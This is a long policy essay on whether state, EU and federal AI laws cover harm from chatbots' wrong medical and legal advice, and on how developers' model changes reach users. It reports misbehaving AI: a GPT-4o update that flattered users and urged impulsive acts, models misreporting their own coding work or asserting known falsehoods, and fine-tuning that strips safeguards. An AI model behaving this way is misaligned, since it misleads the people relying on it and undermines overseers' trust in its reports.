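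That conclusion is weakest on loss of control, which none of the three laws defines. A lawyer could argue that a developer has lost control of a chatbot that ignores its instructions about medication and injures someone. The argument is poor because it would make every harmful malfunction a critical safety incident and the other three categories nearly redundant. The National Law Review's guide takes the narrower view that an inaccurate answer, a malfunction or a complaint does not automatically qualify. It advises companies to check each case against the definition and record their conclusion. A developer that followed this advice would at least review the case, but nobody outside the company would hear about it.

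### Three wrong answers under the state laws

Suppose a man describes chest pain to a chatbot, which tells him it is probably heartburn and that he should rest at home. He is having a heart attack and dies. The developer would not have to report the death, because only one person died and the model did not build a weapon, commit one of the listed crimes or escape anyone's control. The developer also did not have to look for the problem beforehand, because the safety framework covers only capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A company could run the triage test from the previous section, find that its chatbot missed half the asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies, and leave the result out of every document these laws require it to publish.

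Suppose the chatbot gives 5,000 people the same wrong dose of a common drug, and 2% of them are seriously injured. That is 100 people, twice the threshold. The developer's lawyers would first argue that this is not a single incident, because the 5,000 people had separate conversations, perhaps over several weeks. The injured could answer that one defect in one model caused all the injuries. The laws don't define "incident", so a court could accept either argument.

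The conduct requirement is harder to meet. Murder and assault generally require intent or something close to it. A person who carelessly gave out a lethal dose would more likely be charged with manslaughter, which isn't on the list. Leaving the chatbot running after learning of the error might make the company's conduct worse, but the definition concerns what the model did. The answer might also count as publicly accessible information if the same wrong dose appeared on a website. A developer could therefore injure more people than the threshold requires and still not have to report it to the state.

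Finally, suppose a tenant facing eviction asks a chatbot for help, files a defence that relies on court cases the chatbot invented, and loses the home. Of the three examples, this is the furthest from coverage. There is no death or injury. The property threshold is $1 billion, so if losing a home costs a tenant $20,000 (a hypothetical figure), more than 50,000 tenants would have to lose their homes in one incident. The listed crimes include theft by false pretense, but that requires deliberate deception to obtain property, and the chatbot gained nothing from the eviction.

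### Openings in the state laws

The California Legislature mentioned consumer protection in SB 53's opening findings, and a few provisions come close to providing it. The transparency report must state a model's intended uses and general restrictions. A developer could write there that nobody should use the model to set drug doses, and a deployer or a court might later rely on that sentence. But the ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and the developer's compliance with its framework. Overstating a model's medical accuracy would not breach it, although ordinary consumer protection law might apply.

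A developer can be penalized for not complying with its safety framework, but the penalty probably wouldn't cover medical advice either, even if the developer voluntarily added it. The law defines the framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, and a chapter on drug doses would fall outside that definition.

Members of the public can also report incidents. In California, a dead patient's family could file a report, but the state may choose not to review it, though it must review developers' reports, and the case still would not meet the definition of a critical safety incident. The whistleblower protections are similarly limited, covering only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents who disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. A doctor on a company's health team who thought the chatbot gave dangerous doses would have to rely on the state's general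 whistleblower law.

New York gives regulators the most scope to add requirements. Its new office can write regulations and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". A regulator could try to use this power to collect figures on wrong medical answers. Developers would object that any new requirement must be consistent with the purpose of the act, which is to address catastrophic risk, and they would have a good case. California gives regulators less scope. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Broadening the definition of an incident would take a new law.

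### One death is enough in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the developers (which it calls providers) of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and has no revenue test. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

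Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to keep the models secure. They must also report "serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several outcomes, including "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health". The others are serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

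The wording does not set a minimum number of victims or list what the AI must have been doing. Read plainly, it covers the man with the heart attack if the chatbot's advice contributed to his death, and the first person seriously harmed by the wrong drug dose.

Article 55 limits the duty to assess and mitigate to systemic risks but sets no such limit on the duty to report serious incidents, which suggests that the drafters meant the reporting duty to be wider. Developers could still object that the whole article is about systemic risk, so they need to report only incidents connected with it. Another difficulty is that the definition of a serious incident concerns an AI system, such as ChatGPT, while the reporting duty falls on the developer of the model inside it. This matters little when one company makes both, but more when a hospital builds its own system on a rented model.

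Causation is the more practical problem, because the man chose to stay at home and might have done so without the chatbot's answer. The words "or indirectly" help. In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on a similar reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, and its examples of indirect harm included a doctor who relies on an AI system's wrong reading of a scan. A patient who relies on a chatbot is in a similar position, although the guidance concerned a different article.

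The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, spells out this duty. The code is voluntary, but developers can show compliance with the Act by following it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to send a first report within 10 days of learning that their model was involved in a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. They also agree to look for incidents in sources such as media reports and social media posts, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report them. The report should describe the chain of events, the model's part in it, and any related pattern, such as near misses. Records of near misses would be especially useful for counting the harm from chatbot advice, because they don't appear in lawsuits.

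The duties to assess and prevent harm concern systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. One man's heart attack does not meet that definition, but the same wrong dose given to thousands of people could, because the Act lists effects on public health. The word "specific" may still exclude wrong doses, since older and weaker models also make these errors, probably more often. The counterargument is that people trust advanced models with these questions because of what the models can do. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and tells signatories to look for others, with public health among the areas to consider. A developer could consider medical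 advice, conclude that it poses no systemic risk, and take no further action.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaching them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has also been able to demand documents, test models, and ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's cap for a single violation. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. GPT-4o was one of them, so the Act would not yet have required OpenAI to report Wan's death even if she had lived in the EU.

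| | | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot tells one person with a heart attack to stay home** | Must the developer assess the risk? | No | No, unless it is part of a systemic risk |
| | Must it report the incident? | No | Yes, if the person dies or suffers serious harm and the advice contributed |
| | Must it prevent a repeat? | No | It must report possible corrective measures |
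| **Chatbot gives thousands the same wrong drug dose** | Must the developer assess the risk? | Almost certainly not | Arguable |
| | Must it report the incident? | Almost certainly not | Yes, once one person dies or suffers serious harm |
| | Must it prevent a repeat? | Almost certainly not | Only if the risk is systemic; otherwise as above |
| **Chatbot invents case law and a tenant loses a home** | Must the developer assess the risk? | No | No |
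| | Must it report the incident? | No | Probably not |
| | Must it prevent a repeat? | No | No |

Even the European law probably does not cover the tenant. Losing a tenancy is not obviously "serious harm to property", and the clause on fundamental rights concerns breaches of EU obligations, which a badly argued eviction defence would not normally involve. A tenant who lost a home and then became seriously ill might qualify through the health clause, but few developers would hear of such a case. So *c*, the share of harm that a rule covers, is close to zero for legal advice under all four laws, apart from any general improvement the other duties bring. For medical advice, Europe's reporting duty covers the worst outcomes after they happen.

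### The federal bills

A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would replace much of the state legislation. It went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but classifies companies by spending as well as revenue. It defines a large developer as one that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover well-funded laboratories that have few customers and fall below the states' $500 million revenue threshold.

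The bill would also widen the list of incidents, so that unauthorised access to weights and loss of control would count even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on an online forum, interprets this as including any model that breaks out of its testing environment. The change would not help people who ask for medical advice. A catastrophic risk would still have to involve more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, and the same kinds of conduct. Without the injury requirement, it is even harder to accept the argument that a disobedient chatbot is out of control, because developers would then have to report every harmless lapse.

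Some of the enforcement would be much tougher. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would need continuous review by a licensed independent organisation, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million per day for defying an emergency order. But the reviewers would assess whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so they would not consider whether a chatbot gave someone the wrong drug dose.

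The bill would affect consumer harm mainly by limiting what states can do. As introduced, it would stop them from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. Trahan's summary can be read as covering incident reporting of any kind or only reporting of catastrophic incidents. A state could not copy the European rule and make developers report a single death from bad medical advice unless the narrower reading is correct.

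Utah came close to passing a developer law that covered more than catastrophic risk. Its HB 286 used the threshold of 10^26 operations and would have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for popular chatbots, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. A state could next try requiring a similar plan for medical advice, but the FRONTIER Act, which preserves state laws that protect minors, has no such exception for patients or tenants.

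On 19 November Trahan's office released a revised summary under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive. The full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill would then set a minimum, and states could add duties about ordinary harm.

The Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft by the same two sponsors, would be more restrictive. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models for a period of three years, but leave states free to regulate how people use them. A state could then ban chatbots from giving advice on drug doses or make deployers liable for that advice, but it could not require the developer to train a more careful model.

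Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and that the AI bills might be combined for a floor vote in December. Any bill not passed by the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

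## How a developer's change to a model reaches the user

The state laws barely cover wrong medical and legal answers, so they could reduce harm from those answers only indirectly, by leading developers to take more care in general. Developers can clearly improve answers, and there is a fair amount of evidence for this, though they produced most of it themselves. There is much less evidence on how much of an improvement remains when someone acts on an answer.

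### Where a developer can act

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, describes the company's training process in unusual detail. After a model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI trains it on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model responds to prompts, OpenAI scores the responses with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. A developer that wanted safer answers about drug doses could add examples written by pharmacists or give correctness more weight relative to user approval. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a network of more than 260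 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses to health questions, and that it turns their comments into criteria for scoring models.

OpenAI's written rules for its models are the Model Spec, which the Wan family's lawyers cite. A rule in the Model Spec affects a model's answers only if OpenAI trains and tests the model against it. For example, the Model Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

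Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, has experienced staff chat with the model, and gives the new version to a small number of users to see whether they prefer it (an A/B test). Some safety tests can block a release, and in spring 2025 these mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, but it used its tests for invented facts mainly to track progress.

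After release, the developer can change what its own app does without retraining the model. It can rewrite the standing instructions, add filters or crisis lines, or send a message to a different model. In September 2025 ChatGPT began sending individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a more careful model, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). A question about cutting a pill dose may not look emotional, so it is unclear whether this routing would catch a conversation like Wan's.

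Developers also publish usage policies. Anthropic's policy lists prohibited uses and sets requirements for high-risk ones. Such a policy changes what a hospital or start-up has promised to do, not the model itself. Finally, the developer can monitor live conversations for errors and go back to an older version of the model.

How far each of these changes reaches depends on how other companies get the model. Some send requests to it over the internet through the developer's API (application programming interface), and others download the model and run it themselves. The last two columns of the table are partly inferred from how these arrangements work.

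| Where the developer acts | Its own app | Another company's product, through the API | A product built on a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, including training on written rules | Yes | Yes, once the company uses the new version | Only if the company downloads the new version |
| Tests before release | Yes | The model, but not the finished product | The model, but not the finished product |
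| Standing instructions, routing, crisis lines | Yes | No | No |
| Filters against severe misuse | Yes | Often | No |
| Usage policy | Binds the user | Binds the company by contract | Depends on the licence, and is hard to enforce |
| Monitoring and rollback | Yes | Partly, since the developer can withdraw a version | No |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in Anthropic's own app than through the API with no instructions. A company that builds on Claude without writing its own safety instructions therefore gets a product that handles such requests somewhat less well than Anthropic's app. OpenAI runs its main safety tests without ChatGPT's safeguards, so the scores are a better guide to what other companies receive than to what ChatGPT users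 see.

A company may not release a new version of a model in all its products. When OpenAI put updated GPT-5.6 models into ChatGPT in August 2026, ChatGPT Work and the coding product Codex stayed on the July versions, according to *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

### The update OpenAI withdrew

The GPT-4o episode is the best-documented case of a developer worsening the advice that hundreds of millions of people received and then reversing the change. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

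On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it favoured pleasing answers over good ones. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

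The model did well in automated tests before launch, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

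For medical advice, the reward signal is the worrying part, because someone who wants to stop taking a drug may well prefer an answer that agrees, and a developer that trains on such preferences will get a model that agrees more. This is inference, since OpenAI published no figures on medical answers from that weekend. It is not known whether the agreeableness Wan encountered nine months later, in a later version of the same model, had a similar cause.

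The speed with which the company repaired the chatbot's flattery is more encouraging, because it means a developer can correct advice for every user of its own app within days. No state had a law on AI developers in force at the time, and bad publicity and the company's own monitoring were apparently enough to prompt the repair. But the fault was unusually visible. Users noticed the flattery within hours, and few would notice incorrect advice about a drug interaction.

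OpenAI later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as invented facts or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.

### Fewer harmful replies about mental health

OpenAI reported a deliberate improvement to ChatGPT in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating the model's. The company retrained GPT-5, made several goals in the Model Spec more explicit, added crisis hotlines, and rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It then measured the result in three ways.

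| Kind of conversation | Drop in undesired replies in live ChatGPT traffic, against the August 2025 GPT-5 | Drop in undesired replies as judged by clinicians, against GPT-4o | Replies that met OpenAI's standard in an automated test, previous and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

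The automated test showed the largest improvement. For psychosis and mania, the share of replies that fell short dropped from 73% to 8%, a cut of nearly 90%, while the clinicians found a cut of about 40%. Some of the difference must come from the baselines, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated test compared it with the earlier GPT-5. But OpenAI also used the same detailed guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the model ought to do well on the test. The clinicians' figure seems more reliable, although OpenAI recruited them and they agreed with one another on only 71 to 77% of replies.

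Even a 39% cut is large for a product this size. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. Nobody has measured whether fewer of them came to harm.

Safety gains can also be lost from one model to the next. In August 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in long simulated conversations and found that it did worse on self-harm than the model it was replacing, by a statistically significant margin. Live experiments with users showed no rise in bad replies, so the company released the model despite the simulated result and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Unlike in April 2025, the live experiments counted undesirable replies instead of asking whether users were pleased. A month later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra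 System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three kinds of conversation.

### HealthBench and falling error rates

OpenAI evaluates medical answers mainly with HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria that physicians wrote. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it has about 48,000 criteria, which cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context, and whether the model follows instructions. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grades the answers, and OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. Doctors could improve the answers of September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025 newer models alone scored higher than the doctors.

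The scores kept rising in 2026, but unevenly. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.3 Instant, the free ChatGPT model in March, scored 49.6 out of 100, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.0 in August, and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 in September. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test of tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot, the same models scored 32.9, 54.0 and 64.7. The gains were much larger on clinicians' tasks than on the original test, which is closer to what patients ask. OpenAI thinks the original test is near a noise ceiling, where differences between good models are too small to tell from chance.

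Part of the improvement also comes from how OpenAI calculates the score. Long answers satisfy more criteria because they cover more ground, so OpenAI deducts points for length and adds points for brevity. Between GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, the adjusted HealthBench score rose by 3.6 points and the unadjusted score by 1.2, so two-thirds of the adjusted gain is credit for shorter answers. Rewarding brevity is reasonable, since a frightened person reads a short answer more easily, but a shorter answer doesn't mean the medical advice is better.

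Outsiders can check scores on HealthBench, which is public and on which Anthropic reports results for Claude, but not OpenAI's figures from live traffic. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in the two months before June 2026. An automated monitor flags these problems, so the figure covers only errors it can recognise. In a separate comparison, physicians answered representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a second panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher. The panel also found that the model missed warning signs, or failed to refer someone to care, less often than the physicians who wrote answers.

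There is much less evidence on legal advice. In August 2026 OpenAI tested its models on a set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, using another AI model to check each claim against the web. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, did slightly better than Sol. OpenAI did not separate the legal prompts from the others. It chose the prompts because they were hard, so the results don't show how often an ordinary question about an eviction notice gets a wrong answer. The Next Web (2026) reports that the rate of invented facts fell from 12.2% to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

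New models do not always make fewer errors. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but invented facts slightly more often, and that it sometimes stated an answer confidently when it was unsure. A model can become both more accurate and more likely to invent facts if it declines fewer questions. For someone without a lawyer, a wrong answer may be worse than none, as it was for the people who filed invented citations.

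### The vanishing disclaimer

AI models became less likely to include medical disclaimers between 2022 and 2025. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models from five developers on 500 medical questions drawn from common web searches, asking each question three times. The study looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. These disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from 2022, 12.4% from 2023, 7.5% from 2024 and 0.97% from 2025. For questions about medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

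The decline in disclaimers is real, but the 2022 baseline is weak because it comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its mental health answers but to only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions. Wan asked the latter kind of question, where the disclaimer rate had almost no room to fall.

Sharma and colleagues could not tell which design decisions caused the fall, because developers don't publish them. User preference is a plausible reason. OpenAI counts it as progress that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to add caveats the company considers excessive.

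A disclaimer is also different from advice to see a doctor, which Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count. *Curbside Chatbots*, an audit of mental health answers, counted both. Across 41 models and 35,055 answers, 11% contained a disclaimer and 85% advised seeing a professional. When the question read as if a patient had typed it, GPT-5.6 Sol advised seeing a professional every time and never added a disclaimer. People who checked a sample of the audit's automated coding found this advice in fewer answers (74% against 85%) and often disagreed with each other about what counted. Even so, developers seem to have dropped the disclaimer and kept the advice to see a professional.

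The audit also makes Claude Opus 4.5's low referral rate of 63.5% look better. The model referred 86% of people who wrote as patients and only 18% of those who wrote as clinicians, who presumably did not need a referral.

Neither study involved patients reading the answers, so neither can show whether a disclaimer changes what people do. Sharma and colleagues want developers to put one in every medical answer. That rule is attractive because it would be easy to legislate and inspect, but it might have no effect on harm, since ChatGPT did at first tell Wan to consult a physician.

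### What other companies change

A model can lose its safeguards when another company fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps a clinic's own records. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) collects the technical studies on this effect. Researchers have cheaply removed a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. In one study, they covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own service so that it would act on harmful instructions. In another, more relevant to honest companies, fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets also weakened the safeguards unintentionally.

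These experiments mostly test whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. It is reasonable to guess that fine-tuning also makes a model less likely to ask about symptoms or send people to hospital, but the studies don't test this. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", and suggest this may be because it is hard to trace an injury back to a modification. Many companies are involved, with more than 18,000 organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models by late 2023.

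Mistakes are also hard to find because responsibility is split between the developer and the company that adapts the model. The company knows only part of how the developer built the model, and the developer can't predict every adaptation. For example, a clinic could weaken a safeguard it never knew about.

A deployer can also change a model's answers without fine-tuning, by writing its own standing instructions. Anthropic reports that, at least in some circumstances, Claude Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false more often than Anthropic's other recent models do. A company selling supplements could exploit that. Instructions can also improve advice, as the Fitbit trial showed.

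Whether and when a change reaches the user also depends on which version of the model a product uses. *Curbside Chatbots* accessed some of its models through names that the developer can point to a new version without notice. A product that uses such a name automatically receives every improvement and every regression. Where the developer offers one, a product can instead use a dated version that stays the same. This is sensible for a hospital that has tested its symptom checker and doesn't want it to change overnight, but a developer's later fix won't reach the hospital's users until the hospital tests and adopts it.

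### What the model doesn't know

An accurate model can still give bad advice if it lacks information about the person. OpenAI now lets users connect their health records to ChatGPT, which should help, but only in OpenAI's own app. The company has also built summaries that carry warning signs forward within a conversation and into later ones, to catch risks that become clear only over time. So far these are limited to self-harm and harm to others, so they don't cover a medication taper that goes wrong over three weeks.

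When a model has no information about the user, it responds according to how the question is written. *Curbside Chatbots* gave each model the same 19 cases written as a clinician's clipped notes, a relative's description, and a patient's hurried message. When the models mentioned two antipsychotic drugs for obsessive-compulsive disorder, they gave a dose in 80 of 211 answers to the clinician versions and in 4 of 82 answers to the others. This is sensible if the model has guessed correctly who is asking. But a patient who copies a line from a medical chart may look like a clinician, and could then get the doses without the referral. The audit did not test that case.

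Caution towards patients also adds to *D*, the harm that safety measures can do by removing useful answers. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved one drug for binge-eating disorder, lisdexamfetamine. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models suggested it in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. The figure for patients rose to 79% when they asked specifically about medication. So most patients would hear of the drug only if they already knew to ask about medication.

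The last loss happens when the user talks to the model. In the Oxford trial, people who left out symptoms or passed over the right suggestion did much worse than the model alone. HealthBench and the other company tests grade the model's replies, so they can't measure this loss. OpenAI trains its models to ask for missing context, and its physicians reported that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to do so less often than older models. That should prevent some of the loss, but measuring how much would require real users, and none of OpenAI's published figures comes from a trial that followed users to see what they did.

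### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a well-known argument against putting safety duties on developers. Their central example is an email that tricks someone into clicking a harmful link. The email is ordinary text about an urgent deadline, and it is criminal only because of the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To avoid writing such emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biology questions and disinformation. Since the model lacks the context that separates good uses from bad ones, they argue, trying to build a model that nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer that nobody can misuse, and the main defences have to be outside the model.

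Narayanan and Kapoor do not extend this argument to medical advice, though people who oppose developer-level rules can easily stretch it that far. They state that their essay is mainly about misuse and does not cover overreliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice. To understand those harms, they write, "studying models makes sense." The reasons are fairly clear. A person asking about chest pain has every reason to give the context, and a wrong dose is wrong whoever reads it, whereas the text of the fraudster's email has nothing wrong with it.

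Context still matters for accidents, though they say their argument applies less strongly there. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, argues that some measures work best on the model and others on the product or its setting, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help.

Another reply is that most people who ask a chatbot for medical advice probably use a developer's own app. This is an inference from the size of ChatGPT, which 230 million people a week ask about health. The figure leaves out AI answers in search engines, hospital portals and apps that run on rented models, and there is no equivalent figure for legal questions. A developer that runs its own chatbot has the user's messages, and often earlier conversations and health records. Every row of the earlier table applies to people who use the developer's app.

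### Do tests for catastrophic risk help?

The state laws require developers to assess catastrophic risks, so their effect on everyday medical and legal advice depends on whether that work also improves the advice. The companies' documents contain little evidence that it does.

OpenAI assesses severe risks under its Preparedness Framework, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It reports health results in a separate section. When it updated GPT-5.6 for ChatGPT in August 2026, the severe-risk ratings were the same as for the July versions. The updated models still scored much better on health than the one they replaced in ChatGPT, with Sol scoring 15.6 points higher on HealthBench Professional. The published account does not link that gain to the severe-risk work. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen also could not have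 caught the flattery of April 2025, because flattery is a way of responding, not a dangerous ability.

Side benefits are more likely from training a model to be honest and to stay within its instructions, which developers do partly to prevent loss of control. A model that learns not to claim it has run a test it never ran might also be less likely to invent a court case. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra misreported its own coding work about a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also made substantially fewer factual errors in conversations that users had flagged. But Astra was more capable in nearly every respect, so the first improvement may not have caused the second.

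Claude Opus 5 is a better test because its results were mixed. Anthropic called it the company's most aligned model to date on its automated audit of behaviour, but it invented facts slightly more often than its predecessor. One model can't settle the matter, but it shows that a developer can make progress on the risks it worries about most while the errors that mislead a patient or a tenant become slightly more common.

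## How rules on one company change what the other does

When a hospital builds a symptom checker on a model rented from a developer, each decides how much to spend on safety. Either may spend less if it expects the other to make up the difference. A rule on one company can therefore change what the other does, and in some conditions it makes the product less safe than having no rule would.

### Regulating the model, the use or the company

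California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first serious American attempt to regulate AI models themselves. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing to train. Developers of these models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). They would also have needed a way to turn off the models they controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

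The best reason to regulate the model is that a fault introduced in training reaches everyone who uses the model, and neither patients nor hospitals can easily detect it from outside. Supporters also say that regulating the model puts the paperwork on a few developers and leaves everyone else free to use AI as they like.

Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He warned in his veto message that it could give the public a "false sense of security", because it covered only the largest models and smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator behind the bill, called the veto a "setback" for people who want oversight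 of very large companies, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*.

Newsom was writing about catastrophes, but his objection to regulating models by size is stronger for medical advice, because a small model can get a drug dose wrong at least as easily as a large one. SB 1047 would not have covered the mistake in either case, because the harm would fall below its threshold. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and left out the duty of reasonable care.

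People who want to regulate how AI is used point out that one model can write a poem and calculate a dose, and only the dose needs a doctor's care. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) points out that no single law governs how companies build computers, but a company that uses a computer to harm a consumer is liable. His employer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies and so has an interest in the outcome. The firm's later podcast, *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, adds that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and soon out of date.

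Rules on use have their own problems. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that policymakers developed many of their tools for AI that does one task, and that those tools carry assumptions from that time. One example, from Ball and Ramakrishnan, is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and businesses using AI, except small ones, whenever an AI system made a decision that materially affected someone's access to a job or to services such as health care. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A bill like this could cover a clinic that uses AI to sort appointment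 requests but miss a patient at home who asks ChatGPT about chest pain, since the chatbot's answer does not decide access to anything.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating AI companies rather than individual models. In their example, duties would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. They compare AI with banking, where one bad process can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast it with drugs, which don't usually change after they leave the factory. ChatGPT changed quickly in April 2025, when an update made it flatter users within days. A duty on the company would also cover small models that a compute threshold misses. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that SB 1047 would have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding.

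A company-wide duty has an advantage for chatbot advice because it could cover everything that shapes an answer, including the standing instructions, the filters and the choice of model for free users. But Ball and Ramakrishnan base their case on novel dangers such as deception by AI and help with biological weapons. They accept that a rule for the largest spenders may miss risks that spread to smaller firms, as wrong medical answers already have. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary but leave out the search engines, browsers and app stores through which people reach AI. They want a new expert agency that covers those markets too.

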